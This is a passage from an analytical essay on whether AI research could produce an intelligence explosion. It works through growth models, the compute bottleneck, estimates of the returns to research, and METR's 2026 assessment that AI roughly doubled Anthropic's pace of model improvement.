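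Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Some parts of AI development, such as mining materials and building factories, are hard to speed up. But research that ran ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The objection therefore rules out unlimited acceleration if some step can't be sped up at all, but it is a much weaker argument against a large, limited acceleration.

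Thorstad lists several limits on hardware: chips overheat if they draw too much power, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Software that runs on existing chips must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are. Chalmers agrees that physics must eventually stop any intelligence explosion, but he sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit. It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached the highest level possible.

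Thorstad's objection about returns from hardware is the closest to the critics' slogan that computing power is not intelligence. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose by roughly equal steps. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore seem to require even faster growth in hardware.

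This pattern is real, but whether the steps are equal depends on the scale. Every additional 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially improving odds. Chalmers had already warned that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure. It is better to ask how much extra research a better AI can do, because the answer doesn't depend on choosing a scale for intelligence.

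### The growth condition

Economists model this with two quantities. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let R be research effort. In a standard model of innovation:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team's rate of progress halves every time S doubles.

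Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^λ × S^(−β) = c × S^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as S rises, so progress accelerates. If r equals 1, S grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, progress slows.

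If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, at every doubling, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.7 instead, each takes 1.23 times as long.

| Months taken by | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 | 12 | 27.6 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 | 12 | 78 |
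| All ten together | 70 | 120 | 363 |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take just under six years in the first case and about thirty in the last. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. But the timetable depends only on λ − β, so λ = 0.9 and β = 0.7 would give the same times in months as the first column.

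With λ = 1.2, the infinite series of doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. Taken literally, the formula implies that software would become infinitely efficient in less than eight years, so it must stop applying at some point. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which world population, if it kept growing as it had, would become infinite in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating for a long time, but then it slowed.

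Automation still helps when r is below 1. The gains compound weakly, so progress slows without stopping. If a human team of fixed size did the research with β = 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and ten doublings would take more than a thousand years. With automated research and r = 0.7, ten doublings would take thirty years.

The growth condition also changes what we can conclude from Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If this took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold, then effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. Chip research is one of the best-known examples of ideas getting harder to find, yet its returns were still far above the threshold. There was no explosion because people still did most of the research, so doubling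 the number of transistors didn't double the research effort.

AI software would escape that limit only if AI could do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the period before it can. During that period, better technology lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, and it also lets AI take over some of the tasks that only people could do. The gains from the first effect soon level off, because research needs both kinds of task. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, and nothing can replace that fifth, even free and instant AI labour would speed up research only about fivefold. Further acceleration depends on AI taking over the tasks people still do.

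### Estimates of the returns to research

Fully automated AI research doesn't exist, so nobody has measured r for it. Researchers instead estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human effort grew. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that Erdil and colleagues surveyed such estimates in 2024 and found that r could be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied from one area of software to another.

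Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the size of the effect. Their estimate depends on r, how much the first fully automated system speeds up research, how much AI researchers duplicate each other's work, and how far software is from its limits. They put the chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in less than one at about 20%. A year of progress here means one year at the recent pace, counting both hardware and software. They call these figures guesses. They describe a very fast and disruptive period, but one that usually falls far short of endless doublings.

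*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts r at roughly 1. Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that tests AI systems, published the paper in September 2026 with eight other economists and researchers. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency triples every year. It assumes the same for research effort, because staff at the leading companies and the number of AI chips have both grown at about that rate. The two growth rates are then equal, so their ratio is 1.

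Progress neither accelerates nor slows when r is exactly 1, so a small error in either growth rate would change the conclusion, and the errors here aren't small. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses for all stages of training, and effort still triples, r is about 2.1. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold, the paper's figure from Gundlach and colleagues for pretraining at the largest scale, r is about 0.8.

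### The compute bottleneck

In all the calculations so far, research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and if a thousand of them share the chips that ten used before, they may spend most of their time waiting.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the number of researchers, both set to 1 at the start. If the two inputs have equal weight and σ is 0.5, then:

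research speed = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

When L and K are both 1, the speed is 1. If L rises to 10 while K stays the same, the speed is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if L becomes infinite, meaning unlimited researchers on fixed hardware, the speed only doubles to 2.

The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 100 times as many researchers | Speed with unlimited researchers |
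|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu worked out how this changes the growth condition. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to exceed 2, because doubling the researchers then raises research effort by only about 41%. If σ is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a team of people could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

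They then tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of computing power by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

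The second version assumes that useful experiments must be close to the size of the largest models, so a company with a fixed amount of research computing can run fewer experiments as its models grow. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, even though the price of each computing operation fell. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

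The choice between the two versions matters far more than the statistical error. By the larger of the paper's two error estimates, which comes from simulation, the 95% range for the first version is about 1.3 to 3.9, which points to a possible explosion. The range for the second version stays below about 0.7, which points to a hard limit.

The data are also weak. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data but fails Whitfill and Wu's own check. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size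 of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

In reply to the bottleneck objection, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. This reply works if the model trained in an experiment only has to reach a certain level of ability, because the computing power needed for that keeps falling. It fails if an experiment needs a fixed share of the computing power used in the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms then make the experiment and the full training run more productive in the same proportion, so the number of experiments the chips can run stays the same.

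AI researchers could still get around this bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat the usable test size as fixed. The bottleneck would ease if AI systems became steadily better than people at predicting large results from small tests. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods show most of their value only in large models, which is a reason to doubt that small tests would always be enough.

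### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and his co-authors also asked how strong the feedback is before research is fully automated. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's data suggest that multiplying effective computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so a tenfold increase adds about 15. With r at 1, the condition becomes 1 × (rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

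Exponential increases in computing power produce equal steps in performance on the index, which fits Thorstad's pattern. These weak returns from hardware mean that each step must produce more extra research to meet the condition for acceleration, but the condition can still be met.

The paper estimates the present value by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer Claude model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach that threshold over the same range, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold.

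The fourfold figure is probably too high. Staff were judging their own productivity, and research effort also depends on computing power, so a fourfold gain for engineers raises total research effort by less than fourfold. If the true gain was twofold, the result is about 4% per point. But the average may also hide a recent increase. The authors expect later steps in capability to help research more than earlier ones did, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

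The threshold itself moves with r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r, if effort triples | Rise in effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest rate, a 9% gain per point would be enough. So the paper's conclusion that the feedback is still too weak is reasonable on its central figures, but it could easily be wrong. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year and efficiency still only triples, each unit of effort is achieving less, which is a reason to lower r.

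One small experiment suggests that returns on AI effort diminish quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors had improved it at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but in the single run that METR analysed, they made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Spending more on the same model seems to help less than hiring people. A better model might find improvements that its predecessor missed, but the experiment didn't test that.

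### An acceleration that ends

A feedback loop in AI research can be strong enough for gains to compound for a while and then weaken. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. Suppose an advance in AI could make later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of this benefit survives testing and reaches the next system, so the realised gain is 6%. If the advance also makes the next one 4% harder to find, the reproduction number is 6/4, or 1.5, and improvements multiply. If it makes the next one 8% harder to find, the number is 6/8, or 0.75, and their effects fade.

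More money, staff or chips can speed up progress in Burtsev's basic model without changing this number, because they speed up the gains and the growing difficulty equally. A rapid rise in capability is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving itself. The number can also rise above 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration, because the first effects are small.

Development time also limits how fast gains can compound. If a new system takes six months to build and the reproduction number is 1.5, gains can't multiply by more than 1.5 every six months, however fast the research goes. The reproduction number also falls as an approach nears its limit. On Burtsev's illustrative scale, present capability is 0 and the limit of the current approach is 1. The difficulty measure starts at 2 and rises to 4 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.8. With a constant realised gain of 5, improvements would multiply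 until capability reached 0.6, after which their effects would fade unless someone found a new approach.

Companies can also accelerate together even if none could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools and former staff. The combined number is 1.1, which is above 1. An estimate based on one company may therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

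*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives another reason to expect what it calls growth spurts. AI is likely to be best at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, but code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Acceleration could also be limited to easily checked work, including much of mathematics and programming, while other abilities improved at their old pace. Chalmers left open the question of which abilities rise together, and it matters because an explosion in AI research could happen without a singularity that transforms human life.

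### How the critics' premise cuts both ways

If better organisation makes AI more capable, the critics' premise is also a reason to expect a singularity, because AI systems might improve a great deal without new hardware. Eth and Davidson note that sceptics often ask whether AI could build better chips fast enough, when software improvements alone might be enough. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can copy a better algorithm to every machine it owns in minutes. The limits Thorstad raises, which are overheating, the cost of factories and the size of atoms, wouldn't slow that process.

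The strongest objection to this scenario is the compute bottleneck, which assumes that computing power matters a great deal. If researchers can't find better organisation without large experiments, the supply of chips controls how fast AI becomes more intelligent. Computing power would still not be intelligence, but its growth would limit the growth of intelligence. Forecasters who extend hardware trends would then have a better case than the slogan "computing power is not intelligence" suggests, though for slower progress than Good described.

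A critic can consistently hold both views by saying that intelligence comes from organisation and that finding the right organisation takes a lot of computing. This is probably the strongest sceptical position. If it is right, the pace of AI depends on money, electricity and politics, because capable AI has to earn revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and his co-authors expect this economic loop to be slower than one that runs through software alone. People can also interrupt it. Cunningham's paper reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers thought that deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to stop an explosion, and a process that needs new buildings would be much easier to block than one that needs only new code.

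AI companies could do a lot to settle whether computing power or research labour limits progress more. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra computing power to others, then comparing the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

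## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in its research. That would be an early form of the feedback Good described. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a company can double its pace without starting an intelligence explosion.

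### What METR measured

Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic shared. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and figures for headcount, staff code output, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

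The main measure in the public version is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This is a bigger change than it sounds, because each equal step up Epoch AI's index requires multiplying effective computing power by the same factor. Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve as though their training compute grew tenfold a year. If the AECI works like Epoch AI's index, improving 1.9 times as fast is equivalent to compute growing about eightyfold a year.

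METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

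Some of the most important evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Their scores continued along the steeper trend line, which makes it harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

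### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but steady growth in compute would explain only steady progress. Training compute would have had to start growing faster to explain the acceleration, and METR ruled that out.

Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be running at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. The podcast host Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted.

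The 80% figure has little published support. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits the explanation but could be a coincidence. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal. One said that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", and had found promising directions that way.

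In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's speed does not equal the company's. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse answer options.

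METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In an experiment it ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have much better models and far more practice with them, so they are unlikely to be wrong that AI speeds them up, but they could easily be wrong about how much.

### What outsiders can't check

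METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important step, which is concluding that AI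 caused the faster progress.

There is some reason to trust that judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Researchers who change their minds after seeing private data are more persuasive than those who find what they predicted, though they can still be wrong.

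The philosopher Toby Ord has challenged the test scores, the part of the evidence that outsiders can check. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this, because one large run can make scores rise faster within a single year even if computing power grows at a constant average rate over several years. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main evidence and are just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. He is right about that, but only people who have seen the redacted evidence can judge whether it outweighs Ord's objection.

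The comparison also depends on the earlier pace. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 13 points a year instead of 10, then 19 points is an acceleration by a factor of less than 1.5. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than getting ahead. That would explain why the estimate falls when METR includes rivals' models. METR's other explanation for the drop is that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to undermine METR's result, but said he came away convinced by it.

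### Easily checked tasks

The AECI consists largely of tasks with clear answers, such as programming problems, so it could exaggerate how much AI has improved at messier work. This matters less for AI research, because much of that work, such as making a training program run faster, is also easy to check.

But choosing which large experiments to run is much harder to check. METR was told that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

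In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude led doesn't measure how much it contributed to progress. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the tasks, the pace would depend mostly on the other three-quarters.

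The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR's own tests of public models suggest the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

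### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it reaches this threshold.

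In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, just under two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

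Anthropic then changed its position. In a filing for its stock-market flotation in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. McCandlish had meanwhile promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". A company about to sell shares has an interest in appearing to progress quickly, but crossing the threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security.

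### What eight times as much code implies

Before METR had this access, Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, tried to work out the speed-up from a single public number. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged (had accepted into the company's programs) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa (2026) asked what this increase implies for a researcher's total output.

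His simplest formula is:

rise in researcher's output = (rise in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the formula gives a research speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, for an eightfold rise in code. It assumes that AI speeds up only coding.

The result barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. Kwa measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which economists also use for researchers and computing power:

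| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, extra code is of little use without more thinking and writing, so researchers spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. In the last row, code can replace other work, so researchers spend most of their day coding and need a smaller speed-up to produce as much. These effects nearly cancel out.

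The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes half but admits substantial uncertainty. The formula gives 1.9 if the true share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The result exceeds 2 only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time.

Kwa also has to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write longer programs to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by the midpoint Kwa uses, 1.83, leaves about 4.4. He gets an output gain of 1.84 to 2.08 with a more detailed model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

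Staff may also write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. He still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate, although some of his METR colleagues disagree. That seems fair as a rough estimate, but lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the argument depends mostly on what they are assumed to be worth.

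### How much faster researchers would have to work

Even if AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, Anthropic's models won't improve 2.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic investigation, starts with a doubled pace of progress and works back to how productive researchers would need to be.

AI progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half. If total progress doubles in speed while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply their old half plus all of the added progress, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

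Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, and AI increases only the labour, research speeds up by the square root of the increase. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares it to letting every researcher do ten days of work each calendar day.

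Cotra's estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, which she finds striking. The agreement should not count for much, because her estimate could be far off in either direction and METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence.

Kwa's estimate fits less well. Under Cotra's assumptions, 2.8 times as much labour makes research on methods about 1.7 times as fast, and total progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa used different weights, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and calculated that a 2.8-fold gain would make research and development 1.77 times as fast. His figure is for the spring, and METR's is for October, when staff had better internal models. AI may have become much more useful between those dates, or it may be speeding up a lot of work besides coding. Anthropic's true acceleration may also be near the bottom of METR's range, which would require far less labour.

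Many well-informed people had expected less. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong.

### Short tasks and rising costs

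In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam thinks that benchmarks misrepresent what AI can do inside an AI company. He compares them with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on how often their models succeed at real research tasks.

The comparison uses a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a person. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026. Naam calculates that on real tasks the figure is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made because researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extending METR's benchmark with the Epoch index would predict horizons 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

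Part of that gap arises because METR's times are for skilled programmers in general, whereas an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times as fast. Even after dividing by ten, a three- to fourfold gap remains. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap was widening.

These figures are consistent with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because an assistant can be very useful without being reliable. Suppose an AI system succeeds at one in five attempts at a long task, and a researcher can spot a success quickly. Ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. The researcher saves a lot of time even though the task is far beyond the system's 80% horizon.

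Naam's evidence counts more against the idea that AI will soon run the research by itself. If people must check an assistant every 15 minutes, their share of the work limits how fast the research can go. His data come from OpenAI and Google, however, and Anthropic has not released comparable figures. He calls that secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace.

Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think much of the faster progress may reflect faster growth in inputs such as spending. They don't settle how much AI contributed. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company also spends money on staff, data, experiments and running its own AI agents.

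The last item makes the disagreement partly a matter of accounting. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running Claude for its researchers and progress speeds up, an economist can credit the spending and METR can credit the AI, and both are right. The distinction matters because if each further gain costs much more than the last, the acceleration will end when the money runs out, unless better AI makes the same work cheaper or earns enough to pay for it.

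### A doubled pace and a pace that keeps rising

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising. Taking the old pace as one unit a year, the difference looks like this:

| Total progress after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pace doubles once | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pace doubles every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |

After one year, the last two rows are identical, and METR has about one year of data since the change.

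Scores from within the year help only a little in telling a sudden speedup from a gradual one. Suppose an index used to rise 10 points a year. Its pace might have jumped to 19 points a year in October 2025 and stayed there, or it might have climbed steadily from 10 to 28 over the following year. Both paths give the same score in October 2026, and they differ most halfway through, by a little over 2 points. That difference would be very hard to detect with only a handful of models and some random variation in their scores.

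Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tried to distinguish the shapes using data from the whole field. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. The candidates included a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a definite date. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration.

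Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which suggests a new method rather than AI doing research. A new method can speed up progress for years without any feedback, and the Epoch AI result shows how easily that can look like the start of an explosion. As Todd notes, Epoch AI dates the faster trend on its index to early 2024, which is where METR's baseline begins. Anthropic's doubling, if real, would therefore come on top of an acceleration the field had already experienced.

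If AI research held steady at double its old pace, that would be evidence that AI's contribution was growing, because ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year. Doubling the pace of efficiency gains would then mean a ninefold gain each year instead of a threefold one, and sustaining it would require research effort to grow ninefold each year too. If staff and chips still supply only a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year. A single improvement in research tools would raise the pace for a while, but it would then fall back towards the old rate.

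So if METR is right that AI has sustained the faster pace, AI's help has probably been growing. But the pace itself may not keep rising, because that would require the help to grow even faster. If it did keep rising, Rodriguez writes, two years of progress would take one year, the next two years' worth would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. An endless series of these steps would take only two years in total, so the sequence has to break down somewhere, like the growth formulas that predict infinite efficiency.

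METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it said the acceleration could itself be increasing. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

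## Whether singularity forecasts can be tested

METR's data from Anthropic fit both a one-off jump in the pace of research and the start of a runaway, but a few more years of measurement could tell the two apart. Critics who call the singularity a belief doubt that its supporters would accept any such test. They make four complaints:

- Nobody has defined the claim.
- No observation could refute it.
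- It copies religious stories about the end of the world.
- It serves the interests of the people who make it.

A singularity forecast can be tested only if it is defined and evidence could refute it. Religious roots and self-interest are reasons to distrust a forecaster, but the forecast may still be true.

### Undefined and irrefutable claims

In July 2026, after Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both said that the singularity had arrived, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives talking this way had defined the word. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of disagreements about AI's future, cites a count of at least nine overlapping concepts of the singularity.

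This is a fair complaint about the executives, but not about every singularity claim. Marcus himself went through several definitions, including Good's, and argued that present AI meets none of them, which he could do only because those definitions are specific enough to test.

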